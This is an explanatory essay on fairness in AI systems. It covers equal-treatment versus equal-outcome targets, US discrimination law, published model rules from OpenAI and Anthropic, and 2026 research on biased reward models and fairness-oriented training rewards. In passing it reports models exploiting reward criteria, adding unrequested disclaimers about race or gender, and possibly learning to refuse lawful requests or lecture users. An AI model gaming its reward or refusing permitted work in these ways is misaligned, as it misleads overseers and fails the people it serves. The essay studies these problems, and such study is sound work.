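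Calibration does not guarantee fairness either. A bank that wanted to avoid Black borrowers could judge everyone solely by the default rate in their neighbourhood. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood defaulted equally often, its scores would be calibrated, but it would turn away many creditworthy Black applicants in poorer areas.

Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore see the impossibility theorems mostly as proof that several flawed measures are incompatible. In a longer version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) conclude that both kinds of constraint typically lead to policies that are worse than an available alternative on every goal the decision-maker has.

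The argument relies on accurate estimates of risk. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) say in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that COMPAS lacks them. Its data record arrests, and nobody has reliable figures on who commits crimes. They find that models like COMPAS amplify the racial bias already in the records, and that fairness constraints can correct some of this distortion without losing the kind of accuracy that matters.

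This is a good reply where records are biased, and Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that arrests for minor offences can exaggerate Black defendants' risk. But a parity constraint corrects for the bias only if the gap it removes is about as large as the bias. If policing explained 4 of the 12 points between 51% and 39%, forcing the groups to match would overcorrect. Predicting something the police record more evenly, such as arrests for violence, would be better.

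The case against parity is also weaker for hiring than for bail, because an employer with a fixed number of jobs can't make both groups worse off just by moving jobs between them. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves accept that scarce places or wider social benefits, such as a diverse student body, may justify different standards.

### Levelling down

When the quantity to be shared isn't fixed, a developer can achieve equality by making things worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel show how this could happen with false positive rates. They started with a reasonably accurate model and gradually removed the information it used to distinguish high-risk from low-risk Black defendants. At first, the model ranked a random Black defendant who reoffended above one who did not 76% of the time. By the time the false positive rates matched, it did so only 57% of the time. That is barely better than a coin toss,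 so which Black defendants it still detained depended mostly on luck rather than on how dangerous they were.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that many fairness methods level down in this way, and calls the underlying attitude "strict egalitarianism by default". If a developer measures only the difference between groups, worsening the better-off group's results counts as progress. The paper finds that researchers in the field do not collect or report the evidence needed to justify such losses, and proposes that they focus on the harm people suffer.

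The employer in the running example could level down by passing only 120 applicants from each group. This would satisfy demographic parity, but 80 people from group A would lose their places and nobody from group B would gain one. The objection is even more serious in medicine. If a scan detects 90% of cancers in one group and 80% in another, a hospital that lowered the first figure to 80% would make the detection rates equal by letting people die.

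Equal treatment doesn't prevent levelling down. The chatbot that recommended a higher salary to Emily than to Lakisha could treat them equally by recommending the lower figure to both. A developer can guard against this by checking each group's results separately and rejecting any change that doesn't help the worse-off group. This check would have ruled out all three examples, but it doesn't determine how much group A should lose when group B gains.

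### Removing only the unjustified part of a gap

Demographic parity removes the whole gap between groups, whatever caused it, while a single cut-off leaves it all in place. Causal methods offer a middle way. They divide the gap into three parts:

gap = direct effect + indirect effect + spurious effect

The direct effect is how much a group's results would change if its members' protected attribute changed but everything else about them stayed the same. This is what the swap test measures, averaged over many people. The indirect effect works through things the attribute influences, such as education. The spurious effect comes from background differences that the attribute does not cause but that occur alongside it. For instance, if the women in a dataset are older than the men, age will account for part of the difference in pay.

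In the running example, the direct effect is zero, because the model never sees an applicant's group. Suppose again that the 16-point gap consists of two indirect effects, with 10 points from experience and 6 from postcodes. An employer who considered only experience relevant could remove the effect of postcodes. If this moved 15 places from group A to group B, the model would pass 185 people from group A and 135 from group B, or 37% and 27%. The ratio of 0.73 still fails the four-fifths rule, but the employer can give experience as the reason for the remaining gap.

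Even if experience is a legitimate cause of the gap, it might not justify all 10 points. The shares of qualified applicants differ by only 4 points, so the score may give experience more weight than the job requires.

Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, apply this approach to generated text. They give the example of an analyst who asks a language model for stories about invented job applicants, to test an employment service. The analyst doesn't want a character's sex to affect their job or salary directly, but is willing to keep differences that come from education. Their system works in five steps:

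1. It identifies the facts that the request supplies and those the story must add.
2. It estimates from survey data how these facts are related in the real population.
3. It obtains a diagram of which facts influence which others, either from a library or from a language model.
4. The user chooses which effects to remove and which to keep as a "business necessity", and the system adjusts the data accordingly.
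5. It draws a set of facts from the adjusted data and tells the language model to write a story around them.

The researchers tested the system with four language models on three US surveys and one artificial population. When they removed every effect, the average gap in final outcomes, such as salary or diabetes, fell from 6.56 percentage points to 0.54.

In the artificial population, women were 9.27 percentage points more likely than men to earn less than $50,000. The direct effect of sex added 6.65 points to this gap and the indirect effect added 6.96. The women were also older, and older people earned more, so a spurious effect of age offset 4.34 points. When the researchers kept only the effects of education, the gap fell to 4.15 points.

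Education may not explain all of what remained. In a separate test meant to remove only the direct effect, 2.25 of its 6.65 points remained, and keeping the effects of education cannot explain that. The system also needs good population data and a correct causal diagram, and a language model may get the diagram wrong. The system does not make the language model itself less biased, because the system chooses the facts and the model only writes them up.

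"Business necessity" also means something weaker here than in court, because the user chooses what counts as one. A tool that lets its user exempt education would have let Duke Power keep the gap that its diploma rule produced in *Griggs*. The causal method can show how much of a gap each cause produces, but someone still has to justify exempting a cause.

### When history has fixed the answer

Every version of parity assumes that a more balanced result could be correct. That assumption was false when Google's Gemini chatbot generated images of female popes and racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers.

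An accurate set of pictures of popes violates demographic parity for the same reason that a perfect hiring model does when one group has more qualified applicants. The groups have different base rates. No pope has been a woman, so balancing the pictures by gender could only make them less accurate. It also gave nobody a fairer chance, because the pictures did not decide who got a job. Showing diverse Wehrmacht soldiers also obscured the racism of the regime the army served.

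A developer could balance race or sex only when a request leaves it open, as a request for a picture of a doctor does, and follow the historical record for other requests.

A system that sorts requests only by whether their subject is historical would still make mistakes. A theatre director may want a racially mixed cast for a play about the American founders, and a novelist may be inventing a female pope. A history teacher who types almost the same words needs the people shown as they were. The model has to work out whether the user wants an accurate picture or a reimagined one, and ask if the request doesn't make this clear.

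## Turning the legal tests into a written rule for model behaviour

People, a language model with written instructions, or a reward model may score a model's answers during training. If a developer tells these graders only to reward fairness, one may favour identical treatment and another a balanced result. Developers can draw more precise instructions from US discrimination law, because courts have had to decide which differences matter and what can justify them.

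### Four questions for a grader

Much of the doctrine fits into four questions:

1. Is the model judging people, helping a user or depicting groups? This determines whether the grader should compare decisions about applicants, answers to users, or the people in a set of pictures.
2. Would the answer change if the protected attribute changed? This is *Bostock*'s but-for test. The grader needs to see the answers to both versions of the request.
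3. Does the task justify the difference? The employer's defences in a discrimination case address the same issue.
4. Could another method serve the same purpose with a smaller gap between groups? This is the search for a less discriminatory alternative. It matters even when an answer passes the but-for test.

The written rule has to distinguish between the law's two standards of justification. An employer who openly treats women worse has to show that the job requires a man, while one whose neutral requirement excludes more women than men has to meet only the more lenient standard of business necessity. Graders who applied the strict standard everywhere would penalise almost every job requirement, but using only the lenient one would lead them to accept a model that marks women down because women leave jobs sooner on average. The rule should reserve the strict standard for answers that depend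 on the protected attribute itself, and list what can satisfy it, such as a legal requirement, a relevant medical fact or the historical record.

### Six requests

The table applies each target, and then the four questions, to six requests.

| Request | Equal treatment | Equal outcomes | The four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank résumés | Score matching résumés alike under any name | Bring selection rates closer together | Score them alike, report the gap and question weak criteria |
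| Price car insurance by sex | Charge drivers with the same record the same price | Equalise either prices or value for money | Look for a better predictor, then check local law |
| Advise a pregnant patient | Give the same advice to people in the same condition | Give everyone equally safe advice | Let pregnancy change the advice |
| Give career advice to users with different names | Give the same advice | Perhaps push harder for users who face discrimination | Give the same advice unless the user makes the difference relevant |
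| Picture a historical army | No individual to compare | Show a balanced mix | Follow the historical record |
| Choose a screening criterion | Accept any criterion that applies to everyone | Choose the smallest gap | Choose the smallest gap among criteria that serve the job |

With résumés, the model should not close the gap between 40% and 24% by adding points to group B's scores. It can instead tell the employer about the gap, point out that an unbroken work history raises the score, and ask for evidence that this matters to the job. It can do this only if it sees the whole pool and can report to someone, which isn't possible when software submits one résumé at a time and accepts only a number in return.

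In insurance, "equal outcomes" can mean equal prices or equal value for money. Suppose men's claims average $1,200 a year and women's $1,000, and the insurer has equal numbers of each. If everyone pays $1,100, women pay 10% more than their average claims and men about 8% less. Prices of $1,200 and $1,000 give both groups the same value for money but charge men more. In *Manhart*, the US Supreme Court rejected sex-based averages for workplace pensions. US states differ on whether car insurers may price by sex, and EU law generally forbids it. Mileage and driving records might predict claims well enough that the insurer doesn't need to use sex. If they don't, and the law allows pricing by sex, the developer has to decide whether an accurate average is a good enough reason to do it.

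A list of facts that the model must always ignore would fail, because the same fact can be essential to one task and irrelevant to another. If a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant asks whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain, the model should answer differently than it would for a patient who isn't pregnant, because doctors generally advise against ibuprofen that late in pregnancy. But if the same woman applied for a job, US law would forbid the employer to hold her pregnancy against her.

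When a user asks for career advice, their name is not evidence of what salary they should request. Someone who wants equal outcomes might want the model to urge a user named Lakisha to ask for more than one named Emily, because employers may offer Lakisha less. But the model would be guessing her race from her name, and if it was wrong about what employers would offer, its advice might hurt her chances. If she says she expects discrimination, that becomes relevant, and the model should help her plan for it.

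A historical picture should reflect the particular group it shows, not just the wider population. Black soldiers made up about a tenth of the Union army by the end of the American Civil War, but they served in segregated regiments, mostly under white officers. A picture of one regiment in which a tenth of the ordinary soldiers were Black would match the army as a whole but misrepresent the regiment. Google's Gemini made a cruder version of this mistake when it generated pictures of racially diverse German soldiers.

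Disparate impact law is most useful for the last request, in which an employer asks how to screen candidates for a supervisor's job. The model's answer may become the practice that decides who gets hired. Suppose a degree requirement would pass 50% of group A and 30% of group B, while a short work sample would pass 45% and 40% and identify good supervisors equally well. Equal treatment permits either, and equal outcomes alone would favour a lottery, which has no expected gap and no connection to the job. Asking the four questions leads to the work sample. Under *Ricci*, employers also have the most freedom at this stage, before anyone has taken a test.

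### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company's models should behave. In the October 27, 2025 version, the fairness rule has the highest level of authority, so neither users nor businesses that build on the model can override it. Under this rule, the model should consider relevant context and ignore irrelevant details. When it helps someone make a decision, it should not show preference based on protected traits "unless legally or contextually required", as with an age limit for a service.

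OpenAI illustrates the rule with a swap test. A user asks the model to grade a proof of the Pythagorean theorem by a student named Mike, and it awards 5 out of 5. The user then submits the same proof under the name Maria. The model should give it 5 again, and a 4.5 would violate the rule. OpenAI's understanding of equal treatment also allows the model to report unequal outcomes. In a second example, a user asks for average scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test, by ethnicity and parents' education. The model should find and report the figures, and a refusal counts as a violation.

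The company has therefore adopted equal treatment as its target. Its fairness rule does not mention selection rates, neutral criteria that exclude one group, or less discriminatory alternatives. A model that passed 40% of group A and 24% of group B would comply if it applied the same standards to everyone. The phrase "contextually required" is also unclear. An employer might say its plan to recruit more women requires preferring them, and the rule gives the model no way to assess that claim.

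OpenAI's guidance on affirmative action covers how the model should discuss the policy, but not how it should rank applicants. By default the model should describe both sides without taking one, though a business may instruct it to argue against affirmative action. A separate commitment not to allow "targeted or scaled exclusion" could apply to a screening system that shuts out a whole group, but OpenAI does not explain there what would count as such exclusion.

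Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) leaves more to the model's judgement. It lists values, "in no particular order", for Claude, the company's model, to weigh when they conflict. Two of them are "Equal and fair treatment of all individuals" and "Protection of vulnerable groups". The first resembles anticlassification and the second antisubordination, so the list includes the moral basis for both targets. If an employer asks Claude to favour group B because its members have long faced discrimination, the two values support different answers.

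Users have the protection of a firmer rule that Claude should by default never facilitate "clearly illegal actions against users", including illegal discrimination, whatever a business instructs. An applicant whose résumé an employer submits is not a user and is covered only by Claude's more general duty to consider third parties. The word "clearly" narrows the rule further. Rejecting people because of their race is clearly illegal, but the legality of a neutral criterion usually depends on evidence that Claude hasn't seen. Discrimination is also not among Anthropic's seven hard constraints, the things Claude must never do under any instructions, such as helping to build biological weapons.

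Anthropic describes Claude's responses as "more like policies than individual choices" because many people send similar messages, and it suggests imagining 1,000 users sending the same one. This exercise could help Claude think about outcomes. Anthropic's example is a question about dangerous household chemicals, but the exercise also suits hiring, since a model that advises 1,000 employers to require a degree may affect more applicants than any single employer could. However, it doesn't determine how large a gap in outcomes between groups is acceptable.

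*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, including to generate synthetic data and rank responses. Vague wording can therefore affect what a model learns. In an earlier list of principles, Anthropic (2023) told the grader to choose the response that most respects, among other things, "universal equality, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination". A grader comparing a ranking based only on scores with a more balanced one could cite those words in favour of either.

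The companies also test models against their written rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presented a set of tests for how well models follow OpenAI's document. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* reports that the company had already used the document to build a 500-prompt test of political bias. That test measures political slant, so a good result isn't evidence that a model treats men and women alike. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic and Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI studied discrimination, and both studies measured equal treatment.

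Developers publish further results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the seven things the company considers most important about the safety of the launch. These include hacking ability, resistance to manipulation and how easily people can monitor the model, and none concerns discrimination. OpenAI may still have tested for discrimination, but the omission from the summary suggests that fairness was not a priority for the launch.

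OpenAI does want the model to treat users differently by age, applying stricter limits when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18. The card reports that GPT-6 Astra did this better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories tested, including eating disorders and age-restricted goods. A swap test that required identical answers for a 15-year-old and a 35-year-old would count this improvement as a fault.

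### From a court's judgement to a grader's score

A court examines a practice that has already affected people, and both sides can present evidence. This can take years. *Mobley v. Workday* has lasted nearly four years without a ruling on whether Workday's hiring software has a disparate impact. A grader, however, has to score a model's answer from the text alone, often before anyone has applied.

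Justification is especially hard to judge. Suppose an employer tells the model that a job requires a degree. In court, the employer might have to produce a validation study. If graders accept the statement without evidence, the model learns that any plausible reason is enough. If they penalise every answer that relies on an unproven reason, it may learn to refuse lawful requests or lecture employers. A better rule would reward the model for helping with the request and explaining what evidence the employer needs.

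The law also places its duties mainly on employers, lenders and landlords, while a training reward changes the model itself. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that fairness depends on context, so nobody can prescribe fair outcomes for a system with many uses. Instead, they propose specifying the processes that providers and deployers should follow. For hiring, the developer could sensibly run swap tests and publish the results before release. The employer has the applicants and the performance records, so it could compare selection rates and look for alternatives.

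A written rule is also easier to update than a trained model. If the Supreme Court changes what employers may do to narrow a gap, a developer can rewrite the relevant sentence in a day, but a model trained on the old version may keep following it.

### The danger of turning a legal test into a number

A developer might try to avoid these difficulties by rewarding a ratio. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise a common measure that labels a decision process as having disparate impact when

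P(favourable outcome | minority group) ÷ P(favourable outcome | majority group) ≤ 0.8

The measure is based on the four-fifths rule, but it defines disparate impact as a low ratio, whereas federal agencies treat a low ratio as evidence of it. The agencies' rule covers employment decisions and compares every racial, ethnic or sex group with the most successful one. The measure applies to any decision and compares only the minority with the majority.

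That last change can reverse a result. Suppose group A, with its selection rate of 40%, is the minority and group B, with 24%, is the majority. The agencies' rule divides 24 by 40, gets 0.60 and flags the practice. The formula divides 40 by 24, gets 1.67 and does not flag it.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the tester counts. If a screening tool passes 10% of one group and 5% of another, the ratio of selection rates is 0.50. The ratio of rejection rates, 90% and 95%, is 0.95, although the decisions are the same.

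According to Watkins and colleagues, the ratio is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find a disparate impact. Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, and they must also decide whom to compare. If women say that hiring for Brooklyn's fire stations excludes them, a court might use the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City for the comparison. Software that calculates the ratio uses whichever people are in the dataset. The formula also does not account for business necessity or alternatives.

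The 80% threshold has spread anyway. Watkins and colleagues examined seven fairness toolkits, software packages that measure bias in models, and found that six suggested it. One of the six also applied it to other measures, such as false positive rates. The seventh, Microsoft's Fairlearn, did not suggest it, but one data scientist who found no threshold there took 80% from another toolkit. The legal background is easy to get wrong. Chien and colleagues also complain that researchers overemphasise the four-fifths rule, but they write that the Supreme Court endorsed it in *Griggs*, which was decided seven years before the Guidelines that contain the rule were issued.

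The ratio would have more influence as a training reward than in a toolkit, which reports it for someone to interpret. Training pushes a model towards whatever earns a higher score. If the reward were simply for reaching 0.80, the employer's model could earn it by passing any 40 more members of group B, whether or not they could do the job. The reward would then not push the model to narrow the gap further or to drop a criterion that serves no purpose.

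Even so, without a flawed written rule, models often learn an unwritten one. Graders without instructions still have opinions about fairness, and the model learns from their scores. Wang, Shen and Thaler found that post-training greatly increased models' preference for female candidates, and outsiders cannot tell what graders thought they were rewarding. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for a clear public framework for how models should behave. Publishing the rule lets anyone repeat the test with Mike and Maria and notice that the rule omits selection rates.

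Writing a rule precisely can also expose questions that vague language hides. In *Algorithmic UDAP*, Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) translated two legal standards, disparate impact and the consumer protection rule against unfair practices, into technical criteria and applied them to a simulated lender. Under the second standard, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh the harm. Translating the standards showed that regulators had not settled what counts as a substantial injury in algorithmic lending, or how to weigh a lender's benefits against discrimination.

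This defence of explicit rules is stronger for rules that ask a question than for rules that set a threshold. A grader who has to decide whether a task justifies a difference must look for a reason, but may treat a ratio of 0.81 as sufficient without one. A developer can still use the ratio as the agencies do, to decide which practices a person should investigate, and leave it out of the score the model is trained to increase.

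## Training a model with rewards for consistency or for balanced outcomes

A written fairness rule changes a model's behaviour only if the training rewards reflect it. In 2026, several research teams built rewards for treating groups consistently or for producing a balanced mix of answers. These rewards change behaviour as intended, but each measures something narrower than fairness.

### Why ordinary training misses both targets

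A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where someone has marked one answer as better. If *x* is the prompt, *y⁺* the preferred answer and *y⁻* the rejected one, training tries to raise this probability:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here *r* is the reward model's score, and σ converts the difference between two scores into a probability. Training depends only on that difference. If the reward model added 3 points to every answer to a man's question, training would never correct the mistake, because both answers in each pair would gain the same amount. Demir and colleagues point out that scores for different prompts are therefore not guaranteed to share a common scale.

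Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the same limitation. It samples and scores several answers to one prompt, subtracts the average from each score, and divides the results by the spread of the scores. Suppose three answers to a woman's question score 4, 5 and 6, while three answers to a man's otherwise identical question score 7, 8 and 9. After subtraction, both sets become −1, 0 and +1. If the 3-point difference reflects worse advice for women, GRPO does nothing to remove it.

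Training aimed specifically at reducing bias can also have this limitation. *BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) uses GRPO to reduce biased text, comparing four answers to the same prompt at a time. This can teach a model to avoid openly prejudiced answers, but an answer that looks harmless by itself may still be worse than the one another user would have received.

Outcome parity is further out of reach, because the developer would have to compare answers across all 1,000 applicants' prompts.

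### Reward models that react to race and gender

The reward model can also introduce bias. Demir and colleagues tested Skywork, a publicly available reward model, on pairs of prompts that differed only in the user's or subject's race or gender, and where the difference should not have mattered. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and kept those with no racial or gendered words to change. They then scored each answer under both versions of its prompt:

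| | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Average extra score under the white or male prompt | 0.243 | 0.236 |
| Comparisons in which the white or male prompt scored higher | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Extra score for answers written for the white or male prompt | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| Extra score for answers written for the Black or female prompt | 0.153 | 0.088 |

The answer text was identical each time, so the prompt must have caused the difference. The general preference for white and male prompts, about 0.24 points, has no effect on GRPO, which subtracts it along with the average.

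The difference between the last two rows is a bigger problem. Answers scored slightly higher under the prompt they were written for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. GRPO does not remove this bonus because it varies between answers to the same prompt. The model therefore gets a higher reward for tailoring its answers to the user's race or gender, even when neither is relevant.

Other reward models have similar problems. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, added short demographic statements to answers, such as "I am a woman", and found racial and gender bias in reward models of several designs. They concluded that the bias probably came from the preference data, and reduced it by adding training examples. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that race and gender significantly predicted the scores of image reward models,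 in a pattern that followed real-world demographics rather than image quality. A developer who used such a model to improve pictures of doctors might reinforce the profession's existing gender balance without choosing it as a target.

These tests compare matching inputs, but in practice different groups often ask different questions. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared reward models' average scores across groups whose texts should be equally good. The study used 2,000 paper abstracts from each of eight academic fields, and all eight reward models tested gave the fields significantly different average scores.

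This is weak evidence of discrimination, because economists are not a protected group, the abstracts may not be equally good, and averages from different prompts may differ only because the scores have no common scale. But Song and colleagues are right that a model can pass a swap test by ignoring race and still give worse answers to the questions one group usually asks.

The Skywork results need not conflict with those of Wang, Shen and Thaler, who found that post-training made models favour women and Black candidates. A general preference for male prompts does not carry over into GRPO, and a hiring test compares two candidates within one prompt. Wang, Shen and Thaler also looked for an explanation of the penalty for disabled candidates in the training data of Olmo 3, the only models they tested whose data is fully public. Among the safety examples, conversations that advocated equal standing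 for disabled people were 34% less common than those for gender and 40% less common than those for race. This may explain the penalty, but the researchers did not test it by retraining a model on more balanced data.

### Four ways to reward consistency

To reward consistency, a developer has to connect the two versions of a prompt during training. Demir and colleagues drew their 2,582 prompt pairs from four public datasets, which included health questions, general requests and facts about public figures. A language model wrote the two versions, Black and white or female and male, and another model checked and labelled each pair:

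| Label | Pairs | Example | Desired behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Cooking instructions for a Black or white user | Give the same advice in the same tone |
| Dependent | 379 | A list of notable female or male filmmakers | Use the attribute |
| Agnostic | 466 | Advice before a blind date | Either is acceptable |

Each dependent label had to include a statement of what specific content should differ, and unclear cases went into the agnostic group. The researchers acknowledge that people could dispute these labels.

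They first fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on 10,000 conversations that did not mention people. The resulting starting model had little bias but was not very helpful. They then trained it on the invariant pairs with plain GRPO and with four alternatives.

Response Matching compares the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts and penalises any difference. This is stricter than necessary, because it also penalises harmless differences such as "she" and "he".

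Reward Symmetrization scores each answer under both prompts, after swapping any gendered or racial words, and uses the average. An answer that does well under only one prompt gets a lower average, but the method does not penalise the gap itself. An answer with scores of 10 and 2 averages 6, so it still ranks above an answer that scores 5 under both.

Reward Expectation Matching penalises the gap between the average scores of the two sets of answers. Its weakness is that the scores come from different prompts, so part of the gap may come from the reward model's own bias.

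Transformed Reward Expectation Matching avoids this by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt. It minimises

L = ½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

For a question from a woman or a man:

- *x* is the woman's version of the prompt and *x′* is the man's.
- *y* is an answer to the woman and *y′* is an answer to the man.
- τ swaps the gendered words, so τ(*y′*) is the man's answer rewritten for a woman.
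- E is the average over many answers.

Suppose that, under the woman's prompt, her own answers average 6 and the man's rewritten answers average 8. Under the man's prompt, his answers average 9 and her rewritten answers average 7. The man's answers score 2 points higher in both comparisons, so L = ½(−2)² + ½(2)² = 4. The reward model adds a point to every answer under the man's prompt, but this cancels within each bracket because both answers are scored under the same prompt. Plain Reward Expectation Matching would compare 9 with 6 and train the model to close a gap of 3 points, one of which comes from the prompt rather than the answers.

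The method closes the gap by rewarding better answers to the woman and penalising better answers to the man. With the weight the researchers chose, an answer to the woman that scores one point above the others she receives gains 0.4 in reward, while an answer to the man that scores one point above the others he receives loses 0.4. This penalty is a form of levelling down, although the ordinary reward for quality works against it.

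### What consistency training achieved

Plain GRPO made the model more helpful and more biased. After 1,000 training steps, the model had the largest gap of the five trained models on yes-or-no decisions from Tamkin and colleagues' test, the lowest accuracy on questions that required equal treatment, and the lowest marks for free-text answers. Three language models graded these answers on whether the advice, the assumed ability of the user and the tone would stay the same for the other group, and whether the answer made unnecessary comments about race or gender.

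All four alternatives slowed the growth of bias, but none stopped it. The model trained with Reward Expectation Matching, for example, still ended with a much larger gap in yes-or-no decisions than the starting model had. The alternatives kept most of the gain in helpfulness, with scores similar to plain GRPO's on prompts that mentioned no people.

Their remaining faults differed. Response Matching did well on tests with fixed choices but much worse in free text. When a user asked about the role of a male change management executive, the model listed general duties such as planning and managing risk. For a female executive, it described someone who promotes gender inclusion. The two answers began alike, but small differences accumulated as the model wrote.

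Reward Symmetrization reduced stereotypes but led the model to add whole paragraphs about race or gender that nobody had requested. The researchers suspect that this commentary scored well under both prompts, which is the method's only criterion. Transformed Reward Expectation Matching received the highest marks, and most of its remaining faults were unwanted comments and disclaimers.

On BBQ, a widely used multiple-choice test of stereotypes, even the model trained with plain GRPO looked less biased than the starting model, although its free-text answers had become more biased. A developer who relied on multiple-choice tests could have missed the increase in bias.

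Consistency training could also teach a model to ignore differences that matter. To test this, the researchers added dependent prompts to the training but applied the consistency reward only to invariant pairs. The model's answers to dependent requests did not get worse, as they had under plain GRPO. But the gap in yes-or-no decisions grew as much as it did under plain GRPO, and the model trained with Transformed Reward Expectation Matching correctly answered fewer of the questions that required different treatment. The researchers suggest that the model learned to distinguish the two kinds of request, but these results only partly support that.

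The free-text marks are also uncertain. Each judge saw only one answer and had to imagine how it would have differed for the other group, and agreement between judges was only fair after correcting for chance. The word-swapping rules do not change names, so the method might not reduce a difference in how the model treats people named Emily and Lakisha.

### Making discrimination one item in the reward

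In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) converted Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 criteria, such as whether a response overstates certainty or gives excessively harsh feedback. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores on these criteria, so a developer can see what the training encourages and change it.

Discrimination was one of the few criteria that a grader could not score reliably from a single answer, because an unfavourable assessment of a job applicant may reflect either bias or poor qualifications. The grader changes or removes the demographic information in the prompt, gets new answers, and checks whether they differ in substance.

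The researchers then tested whether this kind of reward limits the bias a model learns from biased preference data. The model had to recommend either a mostly female or a mostly male occupation to a person whose name and pronouns varied. They altered some of the preference labels to favour the stereotypical choice. Models trained with an ordinary reward model learned much of this bias and carried it over to film recommendations, while models trained with the weighted criteria changed little.

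This is because the discrimination criterion measures whether the model treats people differently, but not which group benefits. The reward therefore cannot directly favour sending women into female-dominated jobs. The bias could still enter through another criterion that correlates with stereotypical recommendations, and training can exploit any behaviour the criteria leave out. The researchers also trained their models on the best answers from a fixed set. This gives a model less opportunity to exploit the reward than reinforcement learning, in which it can keep searching for answers that do so.

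### Rewarding a balanced mix

Rewards for balanced outcomes have to consider a whole set of answers. Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, describe a method called distribution matching, which sorts answers into categories and compares each category's share with a target. In its simplest form:

reward for an answer = target share of its category − observed share of its category

An answer earns a positive reward when its category appears less often than the target. Suppose a developer wants half the doctors in a model's stories to be women. The model writes 16 stories in response to one prompt:

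| | Doctor is a man | Doctor is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 12 | 4 |
| Observed share | 75% | 25% |
| Target share | 50% | 50% |
| Reward for each story | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Reward after subtracting the average | −0.125 | +0.375 |

Training then makes stories about female doctors more likely. If their share rose above the target, the rewards would change sign, and if it matched the target, every reward would be zero. The developer could instead set the target to the actual share of women among doctors. The method works with either target, so the developer needs some other reason to choose between them.

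Kulkarni and colleagues mention fairness as a possible use, but they tested the method on languages rather than demographic groups. In their main experiments, a model solved mathematics problems in five natural languages or wrote programs in five programming languages. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model drifted towards one language, such as Chinese on one set of problems and Spanish on another. With the added reward, it came close to using all five equally. Its accuracy was typically 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than with the reward for correctness alone, partly because it had to use languages it was less capable in.

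The simple formula worked poorly for rare categories. If the target is 10% and the observed share is 1%, the reward is 0.09, slightly less than the 0.10 for a category with a target of 50% and an observed share of 40%. One alternative divides the target by the observed share and subtracts 1, which gives rewards of 9 and 0.25 in these two cases. A stronger correction of this kind usually matched the targets more closely.

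No version of the formula can recover a category that has disappeared from the model's answers. If the doctor is a man in all 16 stories, every story receives the same reward, and subtracting the average leaves zero. Some training runs reduced a wanted category to less than 2% of answers. Kulkarni and colleagues first trained the model on examples from every category, but this did not fully prevent the problem.

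Applying the method to hiring would be harder. If the developer counted repeated decisions about one applicant and set a target of 32%, the model would earn the most by passing every applicant 32% of the time, which is a lottery. The developer would instead have to combine the decisions about many applicants and count each group separately. In the running example, with a target of 32% for both groups, passing an applicant would earn:

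- Group A: 0.32 − 0.40 = −0.08
- Group B: 0.32 − 0.24 = +0.08

Two identical applications would therefore earn opposite rewards. If the model can tell which group an applicant belongs to, it will learn to treat the groups differently and so fail a swap test. If it can't, it may learn to favour proxies for group membership, as the model that selected applicants with long hair did. The reward is also the same for qualified and unqualified members of group B, so the developer would need a separate reward for choosing qualified applicants.

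### When a whole group shares one score

Giving the whole set of 16 stories one score for how close it comes to the target has no effect under GRPO. If every story receives a score of 0.75, GRPO subtracts the average, which is also 0.75, and each story ends up with a reward of zero.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, prove this and test a possible way around it. They divided 256 answers into four sets of 64, gave each set a single score, and compared the sets. On most of the training tasks, the typical error began and ended at about 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. All 64 answers in a set received the same score, so the scores gave little information about which answers to encourage.

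Their solution resembles the simple formula for distribution matching, but it leaves an answer out when calculating the share of its own category:

reward = 2 × (target share − share among the other answers)

In the example, a story about a male doctor gets a reward of 2 × (0.50 − 11/15) = −0.47, and one about a female doctor gets 2 × (0.50 − 3/15) = +0.60. Leaving the answer being scored out of the count corrects a slight tendency to reward the model for repeating itself.

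The experiments also suggest that stating a target in the prompt is not enough to make a model meet it. When a prompt described a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, the untrained model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Training reduced this to 4.1%. A model may therefore be unable to follow an instruction such as "make half the doctors women", even if it interprets the instruction correctly.

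One test did involve demographic groups, and the model had to choose books in the proportions in which members of different groups preferred them. Training on other tasks reduced its error by 61% to 72%. But the test measures how well a model reproduces a group's stated preferences, and a model could do that perfectly while treating people according to their group.

### Parity inside the reward model

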